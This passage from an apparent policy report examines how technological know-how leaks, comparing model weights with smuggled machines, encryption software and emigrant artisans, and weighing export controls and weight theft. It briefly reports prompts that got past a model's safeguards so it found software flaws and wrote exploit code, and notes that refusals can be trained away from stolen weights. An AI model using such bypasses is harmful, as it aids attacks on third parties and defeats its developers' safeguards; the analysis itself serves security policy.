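Individual cases varied a lot around these averages. In about one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, usually because the innovator had specialised experience with related products, which its patents didn't reveal.

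Suppose a firm spends four years developing a product, and rivals learn the details a year after launch. A rival that needs 70% of the original development time will release its copy 2.8 years later, so the escape lag is one year and the working lag is nearly four. ASML needed 18 years to get from a prototype to commercial chips, and 70% of that is about 12 and a half years. Counting from the Shenzhen prototype, that would be 2037, which is compatible with the UBS forecast. This is only a rough check, since nothing in the 1981 sample was as complicated as an EUV machine.

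### Why the averages run from one year to decades

Other economists have measured how quickly knowledge spreads when nobody is hiding it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) used citations to measure how soon American firms and universities drew on one another's work. The most common delay between a firm's scientific paper and a citation by another firm was 3.3 years. For patents it was 4.8 years. When a university was involved, the delay was about three years. Part of the delay is the time the second group needed to publish its own paper, and the rest is the time it takes to read, understand and use a freely available idea.

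Lags between countries are far longer. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after it was invented, although newer technologies spread faster.

Even then a country may use very little of it. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) measures this with the usage lag, which is how many years earlier the United States had the same amount of a technology per person. In 1990 Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. Usage lags closely follow differences in income, so they mostly measure how long countries took to afford a technology, not how long it was kept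 secret from them.

| Source | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | A firm decides to develop something | Rivals know about the decision | 12 to 18 months |
| Mansfield | A new product or process exists | Rivals know how it works | Within about a year |
| Mansfield and colleagues | A rival starts work on a copy | The rival sells it | 70% of the innovator's time |
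| Adams and colleagues | A firm publishes a paper or patent | Another firm cites it | 3.3 or 4.8 years |
| Comin and Hobijn | Someone invents a technology | A country starts using it | 45 years |
| Comin and Mestieri | The United States reaches a level of use | Another country reaches the same level | 13 and 41 years in the two examples |

Only the first two rows measure how long a secret lasts. For a capable rival in the same industry and country, a reasonable starting estimate is that the details escape after a year and a copy appears three or four years later. This estimate is less reliable for a rival that can't hire the originator's staff or buy from its suppliers. The process can also take much longer across a border, as with British textile machines, which took between four and 29 years to reach other countries.

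### What the long-lasting secrets had in common

How long a secret lasts seems to depend more on how many people an outsider must win over than on how many people know something about it. A handful of people knew Meissen's secret, but it lasted only about ten years because a rival needed to hire just one or two of them. ASML has thousands of employees, but each understands a small part of the machine, so China had to recruit a whole team.

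That number is larger when a process has many steps that all have to work together. Suppose a copyist has a 95% chance of getting each step right. The chance of getting all the steps right is about 60% for ten steps, but about 8% for 50. Engineers can correct mistakes and try again, but each failure takes time to diagnose, and in a machine like ASML's a fault in one part can look like a fault in another.

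A shortage of suppliers also protected several of these secrets. Sèvres had to wait for kaolin and the Soviet bomb programme had to wait for uranium, but that protection ended once prospectors found another source. Zeiss's mirrors are a more durable obstacle because they have to be manufactured, and a country that wants to make its own must first learn another set of difficult skills.

Know-how still leaks when a technology keeps improving, but old know-how becomes less valuable. Soviet engineers copied the System/360 but ended up with an outdated computer. Silk farming hardly changed, so what the monks brought the Byzantines stayed useful for centuries.

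The atomic bomb also required many difficult steps and a scarce material, yet the Soviet Union copied it in four years. One reason is that the Soviet government needed only a few working bombs and was willing to pay almost anything for them. A chipmaker needs a machine that prints millions of chips with few defects, at a price its customers will pay. If China were content with a small number of very expensive advanced chips for military use, it could make them years before it had a machine that ASML's customers would want to buy.

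## What happened when governments tried to control software?

Software is the closest historical precedent for model weights. A program can be copied exactly for almost nothing, and the owner still has the original and may never notice. Smuggling a British textile machine was expensive, and the buyer still needed someone who could assemble it. Emailing a program abroad avoids both problems and leaves customs officers nothing to inspect. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that authorities can hardly see such transfers and have to rely on audits and digital forensics to prove them.

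The best-known attempt to control software is the US government's campaign against the export of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The dates below are the ones usually given in general histories.

### From munition to ordinary product

During the Cold War the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, along with tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency. The licensing rule caused little trouble while the main customers were armies and embassies. But in the 1970s researchers began publishing powerful encryption methods, and by 1991 a home computer could run them.

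In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Friends posted it online, and people in other countries had copies almost at once. The US Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 but closed it in January 1996 without bringing charges.

The version of PGP that spread abroad in 1991 used a cipher, the procedure that scrambles messages, that Zimmermann had invented himself and that turned out to be seriously weak. The second version, released in 1992, used a better cipher designed in Switzerland, and programmers outside the United States did much of the work. By then, the export rules restricted sending PGP to people who were helping to write it.

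The rules also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Philip Karn, that he could freely export a textbook containing encryption source code (the form of a program that people write and read), but it refused to let him export a disk containing the same code. Karn sued, and a court ruled for the government in 1996. PGP's supporters used the exception for print by publishing the program's source code as books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to produce a legally exported copy.

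Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success in court. He sued in 1995 for the right to publish it without a licence. A judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the Constitution, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed that the licensing rules violated that protection. The appeal court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The lawsuits put pressure on the controls, though no final ruling overturned them.

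The government had already been relaxing its controls for several years. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls. Firms could then export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998, the year a campaign group built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. From January 2000 firms could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and anyone could post encryption source code online after notifying the government.

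### Weak encryption by default

The controls failed to keep PGP in the country, but they weakened the encryption that most people used. From 1992 the government gave quick approval to mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles that number. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

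In August 1995 a French researcher broke the 40-bit version in about eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The 128-bit version would have taken the same machines 2^88 times as long, or about 7 × 10^24 years.

Netscape's browser is better evidence of the controls' effect than PGP. PGP was awkward to use, so most people would probably have sent their email unencrypted whatever the law allowed. But the two versions of the browser had different key lengths only because of the export rules. The rules weakened security for Americans too, since many downloaded the 40-bit version to avoid having to prove where they lived. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick some up-to-date browsers into using them.

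Netscape obeyed the rules because it had offices, lawyers and foreign sales to lose. Officials had no similar leverage over everyone who might upload a copy of PGP. As a result, a foreign spy who cared about secrecy could get strong encryption for free, while ordinary customers used whatever came with their browser.

### The restrictions on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government used export controls for the first time to cut off an AI model that the public was already using. Its developer, Anthropic, had released two versions on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards to block requests that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

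On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either version or giving any foreign national access to it. The order applied worldwide and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic shut off both versions for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

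Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The second lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence because an export might reach a military intelligence service in certain countries. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this could happen in China or Russia, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

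Lawyers doubted that these powers reached so far. The second power applies to a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreigner. It also wasn't clear that using a model remotely counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that remote access to software is not an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users.

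The government might answer that access to a model can amount to a transfer because a rival can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with existing rules for software. Showing source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but giving them the compiled program does not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By that reasoning, the possibility of distillation would not make access an export either.

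The best-documented trigger for the order was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. The prompts led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the matter with officials on 11 June (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and exposed only minor flaws.

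Other reported triggers are less certain. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the same technique, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. heise's *Anthropic*, citing Wired, reports that officials were also worried about Mythos's availability to SK Telecom, a South Korean company they suspected of ties to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said that no such review was required.

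More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic's tests suggest that others did for the flaws in Amazon's report, since several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same ones. But the government's concern was wider than those flaws. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, and the tests don't contradict that.

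Other critics thought the order would backfire. CEPA, a think tank, argued that it hurt cyber defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground. European politicians said the order showed that their countries needed AI that Washington could not switch off. Britain's ban on exporting machinery had given foreigners a similar reason to build their own.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos again and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to work on it. On 30 June, a week after a customer with employees in Canada sued, he lifted the controls on both versions. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan,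 2026).

The order therefore took a piece of software away from its users within hours, which the encryption rules never could. This was possible because none of the users had a copy. The order is weak evidence of how well export controls would keep weights in the country, because nobody had tried to send them abroad.

### China's draft controls

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, in a draft covering 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict the overseas deployment of models that contain controlled technology but exempt access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore keep serving foreign customers from computers in China, but might need a licence to install the same model on a computer abroad.

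The strictest of China's draft rules would ban exports of AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, and of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. China could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights) or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as having more than 2 trillion parameters.

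Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. This is sensible, since licensing can't recover files that people have already downloaded. The exemption also means a developer's decision to publish may matter more than anything the export authorities do later. Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day the draft appeared.

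| Rules | Sending the file abroad | Remote use from abroad | Already published material |
|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption rules in the early 1990s | Licence needed for strong encryption | Not the main concern | Books exempt, the same code on disk not |
| US order of June 2026 | Licence needed | Licence needed, on a disputed legal basis | General rules exempt published software |
| China's draft of October 2026 | Banned or restricted for listed technologies | Exempt | Exempt |

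### Does encryption show that controls on models must fail?

QA, in a sponsored post for the professional body ISACA, compares AI to encryption and argues that "you can't create export controls on mathematics". Graylin and Rosenwasser also conclude that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. The encryption case supports this view for models whose weights are public, but much less for closed ones.

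Encryption differs from model weights mainly in that the know-how behind it was already published. A competent programmer in Zurich could read the mathematics and write a strong encryption program without seeing any American code. Nobody can work out a model's weights from a research paper, so an outsider has to steal them or train their own model, and training one takes far more money and computing power than writing PGP did.

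Encryption software also had to spread to be useful, because two people both need compatible software to exchange secret messages. A model, by contrast, can serve millions of customers from its developer's own computers. QA itself notes that access to a cloud model can be withdrawn entirely, which was never possible with a program on somebody's disk.

The large size of model weights protects them less than it seems to. PGP fitted on one floppy disk, while a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill about 1.4 million. But a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the model in about four and a half hours. A transfer that large is easier to notice than an email, and the recipient would still need expensive hardware to run the model, whereas PGP ran on almost any computer.

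These differences all make a closed model easier to contain than PGP was, but most of them disappear once the weights are public. Even so, a leaked model loses value as newer ones overtake it, while a good cipher from 1992 can still protect a message today.

Netscape's browser also suggests how long-lasting controls on AI might work. Developers are companies with much to lose, so they would probably obey, and might offer a weaker version abroad, as Netscape did. The controls would mostly hurt ordinary customers abroad, and would give foreign intelligence services more reason to try to steal the weights.

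## Do model weights behave like machines or like skilled people?

Model weights are as easy to copy as the encryption programs of the 1990s, but no programmer could have written them by hand. Like a good machine, they run without their makers' help, and the newest ones do work that firms used to hire skilled people for. The table compares weights with three older carriers of know-how.

| Test | Smuggled machine | Drawing | Emigrant artisan | Model weights |
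|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | About the price of another machine | Low, but copies lose details | Years of training per person | Almost nothing, and copies are perfect |
| Use without the makers | Only if someone can assemble and adjust it | Rarely | He brings the skill with him | Yes, given the program and computers |
| Repair and improvement | Needs a skilled mechanic | Little help | Yes | Yes, through further training |
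| Teaching others | Only what they learn by taking it apart | Shapes, but few reasons | Yes, if he is willing | Yes, but little about how to build another |
| What else is needed | Power, materials, operators | Tools, materials, a skilled builder | Tools, materials, an investor | Chips, memory, serving software, electricity |
| Speed of obsolescence | Decades | As slow as the machine's | Slow, since he keeps learning | Months to a few years |

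### Copying the file

In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). *GLM-5 Scales Up* gives a count of 744 billion for GLM-5, the first model in the line. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5 would fill 744 gigabytes. A byte is eight bits, so a one-gigabit-per-second connection would move the file in 744 × 8 = 5,952 seconds, or about an hour and 40 minutes. The published GLM-5.2 weights use two bytes per parameter, so they total 1.51 terabytes and would take about three hours and 20 minutes. Either file fits on a pocket-sized drive.

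The thousandth copy of a model's weights costs no more than the first and works exactly as well. A second spinning mule, by contrast, cost about as much to build as the first. A clerk could copy a drawing cheaply but might leave something out, and William Pollard's drawing of the water frame apparently lacked some of the rollers. Training another artisan took longest. Samuel Slater had spent about eleven years in a cotton mill when he left for America.

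### Running a model without its makers

Many smuggled textile machines sat idle because nobody could assemble them. The outcome was very different for two leaks of model weights that the press covered at the time.

Meta announced its LLaMA family of models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the copies kept circulating, and people with suitable graphics cards were running the models within days. On 10 March a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, released a program that ran the smallest version on a laptop. The escape lag was about a week, and the working lag was only slightly longer.

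Meta had made this easier by publishing the code and a paper on the models' design. Thousands of programmers also already knew how to run similar models, much as Huntsman's neighbours in Sheffield knew how to work with coal, clay and steel. A thief who took a closed model's weights without its code would have more work to do, although the names and sizes of the tables of numbers in the file would probably reveal much of the design.

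In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and that a customer's employee had leaked it. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that each weight was stored in fewer bits to save memory, with some loss of precision. Outsiders soon converted it to a format better suited to further training and merged it with other models. Mistral had trained the model starting from the weights of Meta's Llama 2.

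The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are good evidence that outsiders can use weights without the makers' help. But the largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters and Miqu had 70 billion, each less than a tenth as many as GLM-5.2. A model as large as GLM-5.2 won't run on a laptop.

### What a large model needs

Developers run large models on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 needs at least ten H100s just to hold its weights, and more to keep track of ongoing conversations. Two standard eight-chip servers would be enough.

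GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token, the word or piece of a word that it reads or writes. This cuts the number of calculations to about a twentieth of what it would be if the model used every parameter. It reduces the memory needed by much less, because the next token may need a different 40 billion.

A small company could afford to run sixteen H100s. Renting them costs about $350,000 a year at $2.50 per chip-hour, the rate used in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study of AI models as researchers. Each chip draws up to about 700 watts. A data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, so all sixteen would need about 22 kilowatts.

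Running a model efficiently also requires serving software, which divides the weights among the chips and handles many users' requests together. Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang do this for GLM-5.2. A thief would have to adapt such a program to a stolen closed model, which is skilled work that plenty of engineers can do. The work would be harder on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as buggy, unstable and poorly documented.

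### The gap between the United States and China

The United States has roughly seven to ten times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That is a ratio of about seven, the same as in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put it at about ten.

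Smuggling makes China's total computing power uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of that total.

Comparisons of single developers or data centres show a wider gap. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

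Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. One bottleneck is the fast memory that large models need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives a gap in total computing power of about a hundredfold.

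Even so, a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the Chinese government from using a stolen model. The Inner Mongolian site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At 16 H100s per copy, it could run about 5,000 copies of a model like GLM-5.2, assuming its chips have as much memory relative to their speed as H100s do. Developers of frontier models don't publish their models' sizes, which may be several times larger, but the site could still run about 1,000 copies of a model five times as large.

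That is plenty for an intelligence agency or a research institute, but far too few to serve a whole economy. RAND compares AI systems to "virtual employees" and points out that the number a country can employ depends on its computing power.

### Improving a model nobody understands

When a textile machine failed, a mechanic had to find the faulty part. Model weights don't wear out, but when a model gives bad answers, even its developer usually can't find the weights responsible and correct them by hand. Developers usually train the model further instead, which adjusts the weights automatically. An outsider can do this without understanding what any of the weights do.

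Z.ai's own models show how much a model can gain from further training. Developers first train a base model on a vast amount of text, then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages for the first model in the line. Its base training used 27 trillion tokens. A middle stage raised the amount of text it could handle at once from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens. The developers then ran several rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

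On 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, built on the same base model. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, credits every improvement to post-training. The model's score rose from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, a programming test, and from 54.7 to 62.5 on a set of very hard exam questions. Its hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai had expected. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) describes the release as a bet on more post-training instead of a larger underlying model.

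A thief might not do as well, because Z.ai had its own data, recipe and staff. GLM-5.3 shows how much unused potential the base had, but not how quickly an outsider could have found it. But an outsider could get some help from the model itself. GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 on PostTrainBench, which tests how well a model can post-train other models, up from 31.7 for GLM-5.2.

Outsiders' use of GLM-5.3 suggests that compressing a large model is much easier than improving it. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, recorded 410,074 downloads in a month and linked to 37 quantised (compressed) versions, but only three that someone had trained further. The page doesn't list private versions, so the true number is probably higher.

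Memory accounts for most of the difference. Compressed to four bits per weight, the model's 753 billion weights take up about 377 gigabytes and fit on five H100s. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer must also store how each weight should change and has recently been changing. That comes to 12 terabytes, or the memory of about 150 H100s.

Low-rank adaptation is a popular way to avoid most of this cost. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For example, one layer might contain a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or about 67 million. The correction is the product of two narrow grids, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Together they contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original. The method is good at teaching a model a new format or a specialised task, but tends to be less effective at adding a lot of knowledge.

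### Skill that copies like a document

In the older cases, the know-how that was easy to copy was seldom enough, and the missing skill usually had to come with a person. Model weights may be different because they contain skill that can be copied as easily as a drawing.

Developers write the program that trains a model, but not the rules the model ends up following. They can't write down how it spots a clumsy sentence or guesses where a bug is. This is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, except that it is stored in a file. Collins used speaking a language naturally as his example of a skill that people acquire only by living among those who have it. Models can now use language naturally too, and anyone who copies the weights gets that ability.

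For someone who only uses a model, its weights can fairly be described as ordinary embodied knowledge, like the skill in a bread machine whose owner can't bake. But a bread machine makes only bread, and its designers had to work out how to make bread before they could build the machine. It also can't explain kneading to its owner or help design a better machine.

A model can tutor people in most of what it knows, and other models can learn some of its abilities from its answers through distillation. An artisan like Slater could build a water frame as well as run one, but a model is less useful for explaining its own construction, because its training data doesn't normally include the developer's notes on how to build it.

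Artisans could also refuse to teach, as Mary Jane Camuse did in Georgia. Models sometimes refuse too, but someone who holds the weights can usually remove the refusals with a little further training, which no employer could do with Camuse.

### How good are models at research?

If a model can do the work of the laboratory that made it, anyone who steals the weights also gets some of the laboratory's expertise. Jaffe and Sherburn measured one part of that expertise, the ability to choose useful experiments and learn from the results. Their test, TasteVal, has eight tasks on subjects such as selecting training data, training language models and predicting human preferences.

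The model being tested acts as the "Researcher" and describes an experiment in words. A second model, the "Coder", writes and runs the code and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher gains nothing by being a better programmer. Each run may use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 within a limit of 120 hours. The Researcher sees its scores on one dataset, but the final score comes from another dataset that it never sees.

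Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many from leading laboratories and universities. The experts had the same Coder and limits, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the best expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needed 10, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

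Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an average multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied so much between tasks. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote its own code instead of working through the Coder, so a thief would need only one model to fill both roles.

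TasteVal's tasks are tidier than most real research, because the Researcher gets a quick and reliable score for each attempt. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scores and the scoring method, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, though, and the experts had not worked under the same restriction. None of the 540 model submissions they classified included a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the test may just leave little room for invention.

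The models also didn't have to decide which problems were worth studying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing this by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

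The evidence therefore suggests that a stolen model would be good at experiments, but not necessarily at choosing what to work on. How much it would help depends on the thief's own researchers. For a group whose researchers are as good as TasteVal's experts, a stolen Opus 5.5 would be like having 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments. A group with weaker researchers would gain more. A model might have supplied some of the skill that Libya lacked when it bought its centrifuges.

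The theft would not close the gap in computing power, because the original developer would still have the model. If the developer has nine times as many chips as the thief, a multiplier of 2.3 for both leaves the developer nine times ahead. This is only a rough guide, since Jaffe and Sherburn tested experiments on a single chip, and large experiments may behave differently.

### What a copy leaves behind

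Weights don't include the data that produced them. A model can reproduce parts of that data, but nobody could recover all of GLM-5's 27 trillion training tokens from its weights. Whoever holds the weights can have the model write new training examples, but these will tend to repeat its mistakes unless someone can check them. The model also has no information about events after its training unless it can look them up. Unlike an artisan, who kept learning in each new mill he worked in, weights stay the same until somebody trains them again.

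A thief who wants a better base model has to train one, but the cost of a single training run may not be the main obstacle. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token. GLM-5's base model has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 27 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6.5 × 10^24 calculations. H100s working at 40% of their top speed would take 4.5 million chip-hours, or about $11 million at $2.50 an hour.

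Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that AI laboratories use most of their computing power on experiments to find out what to train. Some discoveries also bring larger gains in larger training runs, so they are most useful to whoever has the most chips. One example is the transformer, the design behind most language models. The finished weights contain little record of the experiments, especially the ones that failed.

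Stolen weights also lose value quickly as better models appear. In July 2023, less than five months after the LLaMA leak, Meta released Llama 2, a better model, for free and allowed most companies to use it commercially. Textile machines stayed useful for far longer. Around Philadelphia, spinning jennies were still more common than spinning mules in 1820, some 55 years after the jenny's invention.

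How fast a stolen model falls behind depends on what the thief wants it for. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued, a stolen model that nobody improved would be 16 times less efficient than the newest ones after a year. But the quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, and by that measure the stolen model would be behind by a factor of about 1.8. For some purposes, falling behind wouldn't matter, because a model that can translate intercepted messages well enough today will still do so in a year.

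## How do training recipes and laboratory expertise travel?

A thief who wants to train the next model needs both a training recipe and laboratory expertise. An employee can take both to a new employer without copying any files.

### What fits on paper

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published much of the recipe for its V3 model in a technical report in December 2024. The report gives the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The rate rises from zero to 0.00022 over the first 2,000 steps, stays there until the model has processed 10 trillion tokens, and then falls to a tenth of that value over the next 4.3 trillion. An engineer could copy these numbers in a minute, but couldn't tell from them how DeepSeek found them or what to use for a model three times as large. The report gives much less detail about the texts DeepSeek trained the model on.

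Google's 2022 report on its PaLM model gives an example of laboratory expertise. On about 20 occasions during training, at irregular intervals, the model's error rate jumped. Each time, the engineers restarted from a saved copy from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. To test whether bad data was the cause, they trained on the same batches from a different saved copy. The error rate didn't jump, so they concluded that a jump required both a particular batch and a particular state of the model.

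Once Google had published this fix, it became part of the recipe. The expertise was in thinking of the test and deciding that a costly run was worth saving. Meta published even more of this kind of detail in 2022, when it released its logbook for training the model OPT-175B. Hardware failures had forced the engineers to restart the training by hand at least 35 times in two months. A newcomer can read how they responded to each problem, but will eventually meet one that isn't in the logbook.

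The results of failed experiments are easy to write down, but laboratories rarely publish them. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model is an exception, since it describes two promising methods that the company tried and abandoned. A rival who reads it can avoid repeating those failures. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) points out that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments. A company that hires one therefore gets some explicit knowledge along with the researcher's skill.

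### How quickly rivals work out a recipe

A rival can sometimes reconstruct a method from a broad outline. Google DeepMind showed in late 2020 that its AlphaFold 2 program could predict the shapes of proteins, but it didn't publish the full method until July 2021. By then a small academic team had used an outline of the design to build a similar program, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and may have needed about half as much computing power to train.

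The best-known case among language models is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 but said little about how it was trained. Within months, several other laboratories had reasoning models, some of which took several times less computing power to train. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the actual lags longer than these.

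Part of what spread was the news that the method worked. Knowing that a bomb was possible had similarly helped the physicists in the Nth Country experiment. A laboratory will spend far more on an idea when it knows a competitor has succeeded with it.

Developers have started to withhold evidence about their own pace for a related reason. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that tests AI models, access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

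Anthropic redacted a few pages, evidently because it thought rivals could gain something from them without hiring any of the people behind them. But companies lose little by redacting too much, so the decision doesn't show how much the pages would have helped. The redactions also prevented outsiders from checking METR's most important evidence.

### What hiring buys

AI researchers' pay suggests that companies value the know-how they bring with them. Epoch AI estimates that the most sought-after researchers earn more than $30 million a year, compared with about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher. In July 2025 Meta offered some researchers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

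These sums are small beside the cost of computing. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent a total of $380 billion on building AI in 2025, according to *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). That is an average of $95 billion each, so a $100 million pay package would be about 0.1 per cent of one company's spending. A new hire who prevents a few failed training runs could easily save the company more than the package costs.

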